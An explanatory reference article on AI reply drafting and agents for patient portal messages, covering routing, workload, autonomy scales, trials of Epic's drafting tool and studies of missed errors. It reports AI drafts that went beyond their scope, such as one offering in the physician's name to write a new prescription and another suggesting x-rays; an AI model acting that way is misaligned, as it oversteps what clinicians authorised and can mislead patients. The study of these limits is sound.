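# How much autonomy AI agents should have when they act on patient communications

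## Patient messages and the degrees of autonomy an AI agent can have

A patient portal is the secure website or app where patients read their medical records and write to their care team. Their messages arrive in the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patients' charts and the clinician's inbox. Epic, the largest US EHR vendor, calls its portal MyChart. In recent years, health systems began using language models to draft replies for clinicians to approve. Some now also use AI agents. An agent is software built on a language model that chooses steps and carries them out in other systems, such as sending a message or booking a visit. It can work under close supervision or none. How much supervision it needs depends on what patients write, who handles their messages now and what the agent can change.

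### How a message reaches someone who can answer it

When a patient writes to a doctor, the message usually goes to a group. In *Taming the In-Basket*, Hadeed, Ameling and colleagues (2025) counted 342,990 messages received at primary care clinics of one Michigan academic medical center between September 2022 and August 2023. Of these, 72.4% went to pools, which are shared inboxes for everyone in one role, such as the clinic's nurses, and 24.4% went to physicians. The count includes messages that staff sent each other about a patient's question, as well as those from patients.

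A medical assistant or nurse generally opens the message in the pool and answers it if they can. If they can't, they ideally collect the missing details and forward the question to the physician, who either writes to the patient or gives staff the answer to pass on. Patients wrote about half of the messages in the Michigan sample, nurses 17.3%, medical assistants 13.2% and physicians 8.6%. Yet a physician sent or received at least one message in about 60% of exchanges at one clinic and about half at the comparison clinics. Software that only writes physicians' messages for them leaves most of this process unchanged.

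Test results often go the other way, from physician to staff. One physician interviewed for *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care* sends lab results to her medical assistant, who routes the message back to her if the patient has more questions. At the oncology clinic in *The Effects of an Online Patient Portal*, the EHR filters messages into one inbox for advice and one for scheduling, and a dedicated nurse reads, triages (sorts by urgency) and answers them. Nurses there worried about working beyond their scope of practice, the range of tasks their license allows. One complained that nurses were "assigned to address everything that comes in", including questions they had no authority to answer. An AI agent assigned the same messages would also receive questions it has no authority to answer.

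Some of the message load comes from bad routing, which can be fixed without AI. In interviews with Hadeed and colleagues, Michigan staff described having no written rules for who should receive which messages, and a physician described getting messages about new symptoms with almost no information. One clinic then introduced a routing guide, a sheet of best practices and a weekly half-day of staff time for messages. Its monthly messages per full-time physician fell by 16% relative to the comparison clinics, and messages copied to several people fell by 65%. The share of exchanges involving a physician did not change. Only one clinic made these changes, and it had staff shortages during the trial, but the result is a useful baseline for judging similar savings credited to AI tools.

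### What patients write about

*Content of Patient Electronic Messages to Physicians in a Large Integrated System* (Liu, Kaercher and colleagues, 2024) examined 4.7 million messages that patients sent to Kaiser Permanente Northern California between April and August 2023. Physicians there once received such messages directly and had two business days to answer (*Evaluation of Attention Switching and Duration of Electronic Inbox Work*). Kaiser has since added a program that labels messages by content and sorts them before they reach the inbox. The program uses language-processing software older than today's large language models and was trained on more than 20,000 messages that triage nurses annotated.

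Medications were the most common subject, at 32.8% of messages. Skin conditions followed at 9.3%, and requests for lab orders and for letters made up 6.1% each. The software flagged 7.6% of messages as "emergent", meaning that someone should review them promptly, and assigned no label to 22.4%. Regional staff, including pharmacists and physicians, resolved 31.9% of the messages they evaluated before these reached the individual physician's inbox.

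The overlaps between labels matter more for autonomy than the totals do. Almost three in ten messages carried two or more labels, and 148,357 carried both the medication and emergent labels. These made up about four in ten emergent messages and nearly one in ten medication messages. An algorithm assigned the labels, so "emergent" means flagged as emergent, not confirmed. Even so, it would be rash to treat medication messages as purely administrative.

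*Patient Centeredness in Electronic Communication* found a similar pattern in a much smaller sample of 373 patient messages. Logistics, which in this study included both scheduling and refill requests, appeared in 82.6% of them, and biomedical content in 50.4%. These shares add up to 133%, so at least 33% of the messages contained both. A plan to have software handle logistical messages and people handle clinical ones therefore has to account for the many messages that are both. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which covered 366 US studies, also found reports of patients using portals for urgent needs, which don't belong there.

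### Volume and workload

A team led by NYU Langone Health published the largest count of portal traffic in JAMA in June 2026, using Epic records from more than 2,000 hospitals and 47,000 clinics. According to AJMC's *Patient Portal Messages Outpace Office Visits* (2026), annual messages per active patient rose 153%, from 0.99 at the start of 2020 to 2.50 by the end of 2025. Office visits rose 17% over the same years and telephone encounters fell 6%, so messages added to the older channels rather than replacing them. Among patients who sent any messages, the rate rose from 2.2 to 5.4 a year. Both rates grew by about the same factor, which suggests that the growth came mainly from people writing more often, if the two counts define patients the same way. In the first quarter of 2025, 30% of active patients sent at least one message.

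It is harder to determine how much clinician time this takes. A study of more than 280,700 outpatient physicians, with data from June 2019 to March 2022, found that primary care physicians received about 10 advice requests a week at the end of 2019 and 16 in March 2020. Their weekly EHR time rose from 10.6 to 11.3 hours over the study period. *Phone calls stable, but patient portal messages keep piling up* (Robeznieks, 2025) describes these as off-duty hours, whereas Healio (2025) describes them as total active time in the EHR. The cautious reading is that physicians spent about 40 more minutes a week in the EHR, which may or may not have been off duty. Healio also notes that the researchers could not see what the messages contained.

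Evidence on after-hours work is thinner than the complaints suggest. Guo and colleagues cite a study of over 1,700 physicians in which requests for medical advice were associated with significantly more after-hours work, for specialists even more than for primary care. *After-Hours Use of the Electronic Health Record Among Medical and Surgical Specialists* reports that 71 doctors at an Edmonton hospital spent roughly 24 to 40 minutes a day working in the record after hours ("pajama time"), and that the figure grew between 2019 and 2022. That time includes all work in the record, not just messages. Part of the cause may be when patients write, since the Ontario specialty clinics in *Barriers and Enablers to Asynchronous Secure Messaging Use* received a higher proportion of patient messages in the evenings.

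Portal messages are also only part of a physician's inbox. The University of Michigan's *Study finds family medicine physicians receive highest number of electronic in-basket messages* reports that 295 primary care physicians received about 15 items per clinic hour, counting test results, calls, refill requests and documents to sign. At that rate, a physician has little time to read any one item closely, including one that an AI system has prepared for approval.

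### A model that writes and an agent that acts

A patient might write, "I'm almost out of my lisinopril, can you send more? Also I've been a bit dizzy when I stand up." Lisinopril lowers blood pressure, and dizziness on standing can mean that the drug is lowering it too far.

Suppose first that the clinic's language model can only write text. The EHR passes the patient's message and parts of the chart to the model, and the model's draft appears in a reply box. A nurse still has to open the medication list and check the last visit, a prescriber has to sign the renewal, and someone has to edit and send the reply. If the draft says that the refill is on its way, that statement is false until a person arranges the refill.

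An agent with access to the EHR could take the whole request further:

1. It reads the message and labels it a refill request.
2. It queries the chart for the dose, the last renewal, recent blood pressure readings and kidney tests.
3. It compares these with the clinic's rules for renewals.
4. It fills in a renewal order.
5. It sends the order to the pharmacy, or leaves it in a queue for a prescriber's signature.
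6. It writes to the patient and closes the request.

Both cases may use the same language model. They differ in whether the surrounding software accepts commands (which engineers call tool calls) from the model as well as text.

Agents can also make errors when they call tools. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that plan correctly but then issue a wrong or malformed command, often because the links between entries in health records confuse them. A well-formed order for the wrong dose is harder to catch than a malformed command because it goes through instead of failing visibly.

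The agent can also fail by missing the dizziness. If it labels the message a refill request at step 1 and drops the mention of dizziness, every later step can run correctly and the patient will still get more of a drug that may be making them unwell. The blood pressure readings at step 2 might reveal the problem, if the chart has any recent ones. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) includes in its definition of a medical agent that it never observes the patient's condition directly and has to act on incomplete evidence such as images, earlier reports and the output of its tools. An agent working in a portal has even less evidence, since the patient might never have mentioned the dizziness.

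The refill also shows that autonomy applies to single actions more than to whole products. The same agent could look up the chart without asking anyone, queue the order for a signature, and tell the patient that the request has arrived.

### Two questions to ask of any deployment

Two questions separate the deployments in the later sections. This arrangement is the reference's own and not a published standard.

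The first is what the system may do: sort messages, deciding who sees them and how soon; handle logistics, including booking a visit or explaining a bill; answer clinical questions; or change treatment. Changing treatment here includes renewing a medicine as well as starting, stopping or adjusting one, because a renewal decides whether the patient keeps taking it. The potential for harm grows roughly in that order, though a sorting error that leaves a message about chest pain in the wrong shared inbox over a weekend can do more harm than a mediocre answer about a rash.

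The other question is when a human checks:

- **Before:** a person approves each message or action before it takes effect. This is the only arrangement in which the reviewer can stop every error, provided the reviewer really reads. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, is the obvious threat to it.
- **After:** the agent acts first and a person later checks all of its actions or a sample. This suits acts that staff can undo in time. They can cancel a booking, but they can't take back reassurance that kept a patient at home.
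- **On escalation:** a person sees only the cases that the agent hands over because they are urgent, uncertain or outside its permitted scope.
- **Never:** no member of the care team looks unless the patient raises the matter.

Review on escalation depends on the agent's ability to recognize the cases it should not handle. Ye and colleagues report that simple measures of a model's confidence correlate only weakly with its medical errors, and that even with better measures the model remains overconfident in some cases. They would prefer a system that is 99% accurate on the 20% of tasks it accepts to one that is 80% accurate on 80% of tasks. That is sensible advice for patient messages, but staff at a clinic that follows it will still have to handle most of the inbox.

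### How published scales divide the same ground

Ye and colleagues use four levels. At L0, a system explains general medical facts, such as what an MRI is, and gives no personal advice. At L1, it extracts and combines information, for instance by pulling a medication list out of a discharge note. At L2, it also writes recommendations about a particular patient, which a clinician must review. At L3, it is an agent that prepares orders or messages through tool calls and queues them for sign-off. The scale clearly separates drafting a paragraph (L2) from drafting a refill order (L3).

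The scale has no level for an agent that acts without sign-off. Ye and colleagues mention such agents only as a future possibility, for low-risk steps that a clinic has approved in advance. The scale also has no level for a chat assistant that gives patients personal answers directly, because it produces L2 content without the clinician review that is part of L2.

Zhu and colleagues, who write mainly about medical imaging, borrow from scales for self-driving cars and surgical robots to define levels of autonomy for AI agents. At the assisted level, a clinician must confirm every decision. At the cooperative level, the agent breaks tasks into steps and uses tools by itself, and a clinician reviews the output before any clinical action. At the fully autonomous level, the agent runs entire workflows and calls on a human only for exceptions. They say no current system fully achieves this level.

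A rating on any single scale of autonomy is easy to misread, because the scale measures how independently an agent acts but not which tasks it does. An agent that books appointments alone falls below the top level because it doesn't run an entire clinical workflow, even though nobody approves what it does. The top level also groups diagnosis with follow-up scheduling, although a wrong diagnosis can kill a patient and a scheduling mistake can usually be fixed with a phone call.

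A third scale, from outside medicine, covers only when a person checks the agent's work. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, gave 450 people an agent that wrote messages for them in a simulated group chat. Depending on the condition, the agent asked for approval of every message, asked only when a detector found sensitive content, or never asked. These conditions correspond to review before sending, review on escalation and no review. The experiment did not test review after sending.

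People whose agent asked for approval only on risky messages felt more in control than people who approved every message, and they were better at spotting leaks of their own private information. This is some evidence that having a person approve everything is not always safer. The finding applies only loosely to clinics, because the participants were protecting information they already knew, in a session of about 15 minutes, while a nurse checking a refill has to notice a clinical problem that nobody has pointed out.

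The table places the later cases by the two questions. It gives the usual design of each, and individual products differ.

| Deployment | What the system may do | When a human checks |
|---|---|---|
| Reply drafting inside the EHR, such as Epic's tool | Answer logistics and clinical questions | Before |
| Message sorting | Sort | Never as a set step, though the recipient may notice a wrong turn |
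| Scheduling and billing agents | Answer logistics | Never for routine requests, on escalation for the rest |
| Automated clinical phone calls | Answer clinical questions | On escalation |
| Chat assistants that read the patient's record | Answer clinical questions | On escalation or never |
| Utah's trial of prescription renewals | Change treatment | Before at the start; the plan then moves to after and on escalation |

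## Replies drafted by AI and approved by a clinician

Guo and colleagues found that most live trials of AI-drafted replies ran inside Epic's inbox. Epic's tool, In-Basket Augmented Response Technology (ART), drafts answers to portal messages for a member of the care team to edit, discard or send. ART has about as little autonomy as a deployed system can have, and much of the research is therefore about whether any benefit is left once a person has read and approved each draft.

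### How the tool produces a draft

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a drafting system that Stanford Health Care tried in the summer of 2023. When a patient's message arrived, the software passed it to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a small and cheap OpenAI model, which sorted it as general, results, medications or paperwork. Each category had its own prompt, the written instructions given to a language model. The software sent that prompt to GPT-4, a larger model, along with the patient's message, the last clinic note and some chart data, such as name, age and allergies. GPT-4 wrote the draft. The clinician saw the message and the draft together, with one button to start from the draft and another to start from a blank reply.

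The Stanford version skipped messages in languages other than English, messages with attachments and messages from a proxy, such as a parent writing for a child. Because of these exclusions and a few technical failures, a quarter of the messages that clinicians answered had no draft.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports a mean wait of 55 seconds for a draft on one day at UC San Diego. If no draft appeared within four minutes, the physician saw only the patient's message. The university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, used the same pair of models. Clinicians there had to open a draft as a reply before they could send it, according to *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025).

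GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so the results from 2023 and 2024 are best read as history.

### What the instructions change

Hospitals can adjust the prompts, which is much of the work of setting up the tool. In Groningen, a team of clinicians and engineers tested each version of the prompts on at least 20 old messages per category and made three to six rounds of revisions. At this stage the team fixed an error in early Dutch drafts that turned "hearing loss" into "no ears". The hospital's agreement with Epic bars it from publishing the final prompts, so other hospitals can't check or copy them.

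The most useful change at the University of Colorado's health system was to give the model the assessment and plan (the diagnosis and what to do next) from the clinician's last note (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024, *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages*). When a patient wrote that her hot flashes had subsided, the model drafted a reply encouraging her to keep up her plant-based diet, because her clinician had suggested one in the last note.

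Another patient described a thin yellowish liquid running from one nostril, and the draft suggested a possible leak of cerebrospinal fluid, the fluid around the brain. English and colleagues comment that this might have suited a neurosurgery clinic but was not relevant to the clinic that received the message. The draft made this suggestion because the model had no information about which specialty it was writing for.

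Instructions don't reliably keep a model within its limits, either. In one of the UC San Diego examples, a patient's knee had improved but their elbow hurt. The 103-word draft began by saying the writer was glad about the knee, then said it "may be necessary to consider an x-ray or a referral for physical therapy". It also said that no test results were available yet and invited the patient to book another appointment if needed.

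The physician's 59-word reply kept the draft's sentence about the knee and replaced the rest. The physician wrote that x-rays were unlikely to show much without a fall or a blow, and that the patient should keep the appointment "for a good examination before exposing you to x-rays". Tai-Seale and colleagues note that the draft's clinical advice was outside its scope.

In another example, a patient had found a pharmacy with a 1.75 mg dose of a weight-loss drug. The draft, written in the physician's name, included the line "I can write a new prescription for that dosage", though it also recommended an appointment to discuss the change. The physician was worried about the strength of that dose and asked the patient about side effects instead.

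The evidence that better prompts lead clinicians to use more drafts is mixed. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that use at a large New York health system rose from 12% to 20% after the prompts were refined. But in a live trial by Afshar and colleagues, prompt changes reduced the number of thumbs-down ratings, while use did not change (included in Hu, Guo and colleagues, *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, 2025).

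### The first live studies

Four studies from 2023 and 2024 set the terms of the debate.

| Site and period | Who took part | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, July to August 2023 | 162 clinicians, compared with their own previous five weeks | Clinicians used 20% of available drafts on average; no significant change in time; lower burden scores |
| UC San Diego, mid-2023 | 52 volunteer physicians, who got the tool at once or three weeks later at random, and 70 others without it; 10,679 replies | Reading time up 21.8%; no significant change in reply time; replies 17.9% longer |
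| Colorado, September 2023 to March 2024 | 166 staff at nine clinics; 21,323 drafts | Staff used 12% of drafts; nurses liked the tool, most physicians did not |
| Groningen, March to June 2024 | 100 clinicians in 14 specialties; 919 replies | Clinicians started from the draft in 58% of replies; no significant change in total time |

The UC San Diego trial has the strongest design because it randomized which volunteers got the tool first. Reading time rose by 21.8%, but the increase was small in absolute terms. In the group that started immediately, the median rose from 26 seconds to 31. The trial was too small to rule out a modest saving in reply time, which fell by an estimated 5.9% (95% confidence interval from a 16.6% decrease to a 6.2% increase).

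In Groningen, clinicians who kept a meaningful part of the draft spent a median of 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 for those who started from a blank reply. But they spent 53 seconds reading before they began, compared with 34. The total time was 153 seconds with the draft and 157 without it. Even this small difference may exist because clinicians chose to use drafts for easier messages.

The 58% figure from Groningen counts clicks on the "start with draft" button, so it also exaggerates how much of the drafted text reaches patients. In more than half of those replies, the clinician then deleted or rewrote nearly everything, leaving less than a 10% match with the draft. Only 227 of the 919 replies, about one in four, kept more than that. The Stanford and Colorado figures are based on similar counts.

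Stanford's burden scores are the most encouraging result and the hardest to explain. Clinicians' task load fell from 61 to 47 on a scale from 0 to 100, and their work exhaustion fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 4. Yet the average clinician used fewer than nine drafts in five weeks. Perhaps reading a draft makes it easier to start a reply even when the clinician discards it. But only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed both surveys, and those who liked the tool may have been more willing to answer the second one. The study also had no comparison group.

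Clinicians' enthusiasm for the drafts depended heavily on their job. In Colorado, 11 of 12 nurses said they could reply more quickly, compared with 20 of 43 physicians and advanced practice clinicians (such as nurse practitioners). At Stanford, pharmacists in primary care used 44% of their drafts, while physicians and advanced practice clinicians used 15%. English and colleagues suggest that physicians get the more complex messages, which are harder for the model. However, the five primary care nurses who answered Stanford's survey were the least willing of any group to recommend the tool. With groups this small, one or two people can change the results.

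Nine of the 12 Colorado nurses said the tool let them handle more messages without forwarding them. That saves physicians time, but it also means they less often see the clinical content before it goes out. Only half the nurses said the tool helped them stay within their scope of practice.

### Reply times and after-hours work at Columbia

A much larger retrospective study, published in JAMA Network Open in 2026, examined 983,154 first responses that 1,542 clinicians at Columbia University Irving Medical Center sent between March 2023 and May 2025. The center rolled out Epic's tool in December 2024. According to *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026), the time patients waited for a reply rose by 8.6% after the roll-out, but it was 29.5% shorter when clinicians used the tool for a reply.

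These findings have caused some confusion. *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) mentions faster replies in its title and a longer turnaround in its description. Both are correct because they measure different things. The 8.6% figure covers all replies once the tool was available, whether or not clinicians used it, while the 29.5% figure covers only the replies for which they chose to use it.

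A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool should care more about the 8.6%, because not every message it receives will suit a draft. Clinicians probably used drafts mostly for simple questions, which they would have answered sooner anyway, so the 29.5% likely overstates the tool's effect. The 8.6% is also uncertain, because it comes from an observational study at one institution, where other things may have changed around the time of the roll-out. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout* attributes part of the increase to the extra work of reviewing drafts. The increase may also have come from clinicians answering the messages with good drafts first and leaving the rest waiting longer.

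Turnaround is also a poor measure of effort, because a message can sit unopened for a day and then take 30 seconds to answer. The Columbia figures are closer to how long a patient waits, so the times in seconds measured at Stanford and Groningen are a better guide to a clinician's workload.

The tool made no meaningful difference to after-hours work overall, with a change of 0.61 percentage points that was not statistically significant. For questions about test results that arrived during the day, using a draft was associated with a 3.67 percentage point lower share of replies sent after hours, but for messages that arrived outside clinic hours, the share was 4.52 points higher. Yesil attributes the increase to ready-made drafts making it easier to answer from home. That may be good for patients who write in the evening, but it is the opposite of what hospitals hoped for. These after-hours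 results changed with the definition of working hours, so they are weaker evidence than the turnaround figures.

### Which edits take the most time, and drafts that explain test results

Averages over all messages hide large differences between types of message. Poursoltan and colleagues studied how physicians edited AI-generated replies and how long this took. Xi (2026) reports in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* that messages about clinical interpretation took the most time each, but edits about scheduling took the most time in total because physicians made them so often.

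The scheduling result fits a complaint from some physicians at UC San Diego that the drafts recommended appointments too often. A physician who doesn't think a visit is necessary has to delete the recommendation each time. Hospitals might be able to fix this with a better prompt or by giving the software access to the appointment book.

Clinical interpretation is a harder problem, and it matters more as AI drafting extends to explanations of test results. Epic's tool already had a separate category and prompt for results in 2023. To explain a result well, a clinician often needs to know why someone ordered the test and what that person plans to do next, but the chart may not make either clear.

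In an exchange from Groningen, a patient who had caught norovirus, a stomach bug, was due to send in a stool sample. The AI draft confirmed that the virus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks and advised waiting until then. The clinician's reply advised waiting four weeks and explained that the sample was for calprotectin, a marker of gut inflammation, and that a high value could lead to further cultures. The draft's advice sounded reasonable, and a hurried clinician might well have approved it.

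Language models also tend to explain too much. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), a Dartmouth study, compared drafts from six models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, with the replies clinicians had written. According to TechTarget's *AI patient portal message may increase clinicians' cognitive burden*, models not adapted to the task gave more diagnoses and treatment plans than clinicians did, sometimes with long explanations of test results. These models rarely asked the patient a follow-up question.

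This seems to conflict with Columbia's finding that drafts were associated with fewer evening replies to daytime questions about results. Both could be true if many such questions concern normal results, which are easy to explain, and only a minority of drafts need careful rewriting. The published figures don't separate normal from abnormal results, so this is only a guess. If it is right, a hospital would do well to limit drafted explanations to normal results at first.

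### The case for approving every message

Most health organizations that use these tools require a clinician to review each reply. BJC HealthCare and the WashU School of Medicine, which share an Epic system and receive more than 5 million portal messages a year, have extended ART to all of their outpatient providers. In an account from WashU, Michael Kriemelman, a senior director on the team that runs the system, says "there is no automation without clinician approval".

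He argues that the tool should do the typing and leave the judgment to the clinician. The examples above give this some support. The physician who advised against an early x-ray and the one who questioned the 1.75 mg dose each changed the clinical content of a draft whose pleasantries were fine. Neither correction would have happened if the draft had gone straight to the patient.

WashU also reports that clinicians answer about 95% of messages within half a day and that about 70% of clinicians are satisfied with the tool's help. It gives no reply times from before the tool was introduced, so we can't tell from the 95% figure whether replies became faster.

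Dartmouth researchers reach a similar position based on the quality of the drafts. "We're still nowhere near the point of having clinicians removed from the workflow", said Tim Burdick, a family physician who co-authored the study. He has reasons to want that change. Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026) describes him answering messages until 9:30 at night.

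After interviewing 40 patients, almost all of whom wanted a clinician to review AI drafts, one group of researchers recommended that hospitals require this review in writing and have the EHR block any draft that nobody has reviewed. TechTarget's *What patients want in AI-drafted patient portal messages* lists a third recommendation, that hospitals decide in advance who is responsible for the content. Without a technical block, a written rule depends on staff remembering it when they are busy. But software can only check that a clinician opened a draft, not that they read it properly. The case for approval therefore depends on how often clinicians miss errors in drafts they have opened.

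In Europe, hospitals also mention clinician approval when they describe these tools to regulators. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues say the Groningen tool falls outside the EU's Medical Device Regulation because it has no medical purpose and does not support clinical decisions, and they add that a clinician always reviews the output. Their reason is debatable, since their own example is a draft that advises a patient when to send in a stool sample. Their position would be much harder to defend without the clinician's review.

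### Whether approval uses up the time saved

Hospitals bought drafting tools largely to save time, but clinicians need time to review the drafts. They have to read the patient's message, then the draft, then perhaps the chart to check the draft. Sarah Preum, a computer scientist who co-led the Dartmouth study, warns against a system in which doctors spend their energy "playing AI janitor and fixing mistakes".

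The time clinicians spend reading drafts can easily cancel out the time they save by using them. As a rough estimate, suppose that a draft adds five seconds of reading to every message, as at UC San Diego, and that clinicians use one draft in five, as at Stanford. Each draft they use then has to save 25 seconds of writing to break even. That is more than a third of the median time to write a reply at UC San Diego, which was about 70 seconds. If clinicians used two drafts in five, each draft used would have to save only 12.5 seconds.

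Heavy editing makes the break-even point harder to reach. In the trial by Afshar and colleagues, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. Unwanted drafts make it harder still. The New York system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response. If the 19.4% rate of use there covers only messages that got a reply, clinicians used about 4% of all the system's drafts.

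One answer is to generate fewer drafts and target them better. A hospital could turn drafting off for messages that are unlikely to need a reply, and English and colleagues suggest adapting drafts to whether a nurse, medical assistant or physician will receive the message. The New York researchers also want "tailored implementation", as one of them puts it in TechTarget. Their results are somewhat encouraging, as NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* attributes an improvement of about 7% in response times to the drafts. That gain is much smaller than Columbia's 29.5%, and both figures have the same problem, which is that clinicians chose when to use the drafts.

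Better drafts would help too. The Dartmouth team adapted its models to clinicians' real replies and reduced estimated editing by 26%. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 cancer patients' messages without knowing which system wrote each one. Epic's drafts scored 2.95 out of 5 for quality. Replies from two newer models in a hospital-managed setup scored 4.27 and 4.39, and the clinicians expected to edit them less.

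This is good evidence that language models can produce better drafts than those in the early trials. But neither study timed anyone editing the drafts. The Dartmouth measure also treats whatever the clinician wrote as the right answer, and a busy clinician's reply may be shorter or colder than it should be. If drafts become good enough that clinicians rarely need to change them, clinicians may stop reading them closely, which would save time by weakening the check.

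*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) uses language models to look for errors in a draft, with the help of similar messages from the same hospital. The clinician could then concentrate on the flagged passages. Whether this saves time depends on how many flags are false alarms, since the clinician has to read those too.

Defenders of the tools also say that time is the wrong measure. A draft may spare a tired clinician the effort of finding a kind first sentence, even if the reply takes just as long. In a trial by Yan and colleagues, included in the same review by Hu and colleagues, 72% of the clinicians surveyed believed the tool could reduce their mental load, while only 41% believed it could reduce their time in the inbox. The point is fair, and Stanford's burden scores support it. But the purchase was justified by the promise of saving time, and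 the evidence for a lighter mental load comes almost entirely from clinicians' own reports.

The remaining option is to stop requiring approval for some messages. Scheduling messages are the obvious place to start because editing them takes the most time in total. Patients seem open to the idea. TechTarget's *What do patients think of AI in patient portal messages?* describes a survey of 1,185 patients in which 57.4% preferred a faster AI answer to logistical questions. However, the survey counted prescription refills as logistical, and some refill requests need a clinician's review, like the lisinopril request that mentioned dizziness.

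## Whether clinicians catch the errors in AI drafts

Joshua Biro, Raj Ratwani and colleagues gave physicians a set of AI drafts that included known errors and recorded which errors the physicians missed. They published the results in npj Digital Medicine in 2025 as *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*.

### The planted-error experiment

Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area took part, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each physician saw 18 patient messages with an AI draft for each, and could edit the drafts before "sending" them. Four drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

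- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply about stomach viruses to a message describing a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis.

Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood that happens when the body lacks insulin. It often causes vomiting and stomach pain, so people can mistake it for a stomach bug, but it needs urgent treatment.

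On average, the 20 physicians missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of them missed any given error. Five caught the ketoacidosis, and only one caught all four errors.

Between 35% and 45% of physicians sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least one physician in five must have edited the draft and still left the error in. This is a problem for hospitals that use edits as evidence of review, because a physician can shorten a greeting and fix the tone without questioning the diagnosis.

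In the survey afterwards, 95% of the 20 physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. At least four physicians therefore agreed that the drafts were trustworthy but did not agree that they were accurate.

The experiment had no group that answered without drafts, so it doesn't show how many of these physicians would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own replies. Some probably would have. The typo is different because it came from the draft.

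### How drafts changed oncologists' answers in 2023

An older simulation suggests that drafts can change a physician's advice even when they contain no obvious mistake. *The effect of using a large language model to respond* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) describes a study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. GPT-4 wrote 100 scenarios with questions from imaginary cancer patients, an oncologist edited them for realism, and GPT-4 then drafted the answers. Six radiation oncologists first answered messages by hand and later edited drafts until they were acceptable to send.

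The oncologists made 156 assessments of the unedited drafts and saw a risk of severe harm in 11 (7.1%) and a risk of death in one (0.6%). These are shares of assessments, not of drafts, because two oncologists assessed 56 of the cases. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the situation was, as did the blood clot and ketoacidosis drafts. The 7.1% applies to GPT-4, not to current tools.

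The drafts may have had a more lasting effect on what the oncologists wrote. The replies they wrote themselves averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The drafts gave more education and self-care advice than the oncologists' unaided replies, but were less likely to tell the patient to come in or to say what the clinician would do next. The edited drafts still had a mix of content close to the original drafts and significantly different from the unaided replies.

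The oncologists also agreed with each other more when they used drafts. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It rose from 0.10 for replies the oncologists wrote themselves to 0.52 for edited drafts. Some of this increase is welcome, since patients with the same problem should get similar advice. But it also suggests that the oncologists adopted the model's assessment instead of using the model only to phrase their own. If a draft underestimates the urgency, several physicians may then make the same mistake.

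### Errors in more recent drafts

Better models make fewer mistakes, but clinicians still have to find the ones that remain. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* examined real drafts from Stanford, written between October 2024 and January 2025. A physician found at least one error in 57 of 100 drafts, but the researchers chose half of that sample from drafts an automated checker had already flagged, so 57% is not the overall error rate. In the full set of 1,570 messages, the best version of the checker flagged about 20%, using a definition of error broad enough to include a lack of empathy.

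Stanford's clinicians did filter out bad drafts. By the checker's count, the 132 drafts they used averaged 0.27 errors each, while the 1,438 they left unused averaged 0.69. A smaller share of the used drafts greeted the patient by the wrong name or included another patient's data. But a few subtler errors were slightly more common in the used drafts, including failures to escalate care and missing advice on when to seek urgent help.

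This fits the planted-error experiment, but it is weak evidence. The difference for missed escalations was 1.1 percentage points, which is one or two messages in 132 drafts. The clinicians may also have fixed these problems before sending.

Tests of model advice outside the portal also find more omissions than false statements. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested AI systems on 1,100 consultation tasks of the kind that primary care doctors send to specialists. Depending on the system, up to 24.6% of cases had the potential for severe harm, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six models separately for harm from what they said and harm from what they left out. GPT-5.2 scored 0.09 for what it said and 1.13 for what it left out. The ranking of the models may be unreliable because an Opus model did the scoring and Opus was also one of the six models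 scored, but the gap between the two kinds of harm appeared in all six.

The best evidence in favor of drafts comes from India. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by editing a draft from GPT-4o. Other ophthalmologists then rated the answers without knowing how they had been written. They rarely rated an answer as harmful, doing so 14 times for answers written from scratch and seven times for answers that started as drafts. The drafts also led to more accurate and complete answers, even though the doctors edited only 34 of the 144 drafts.

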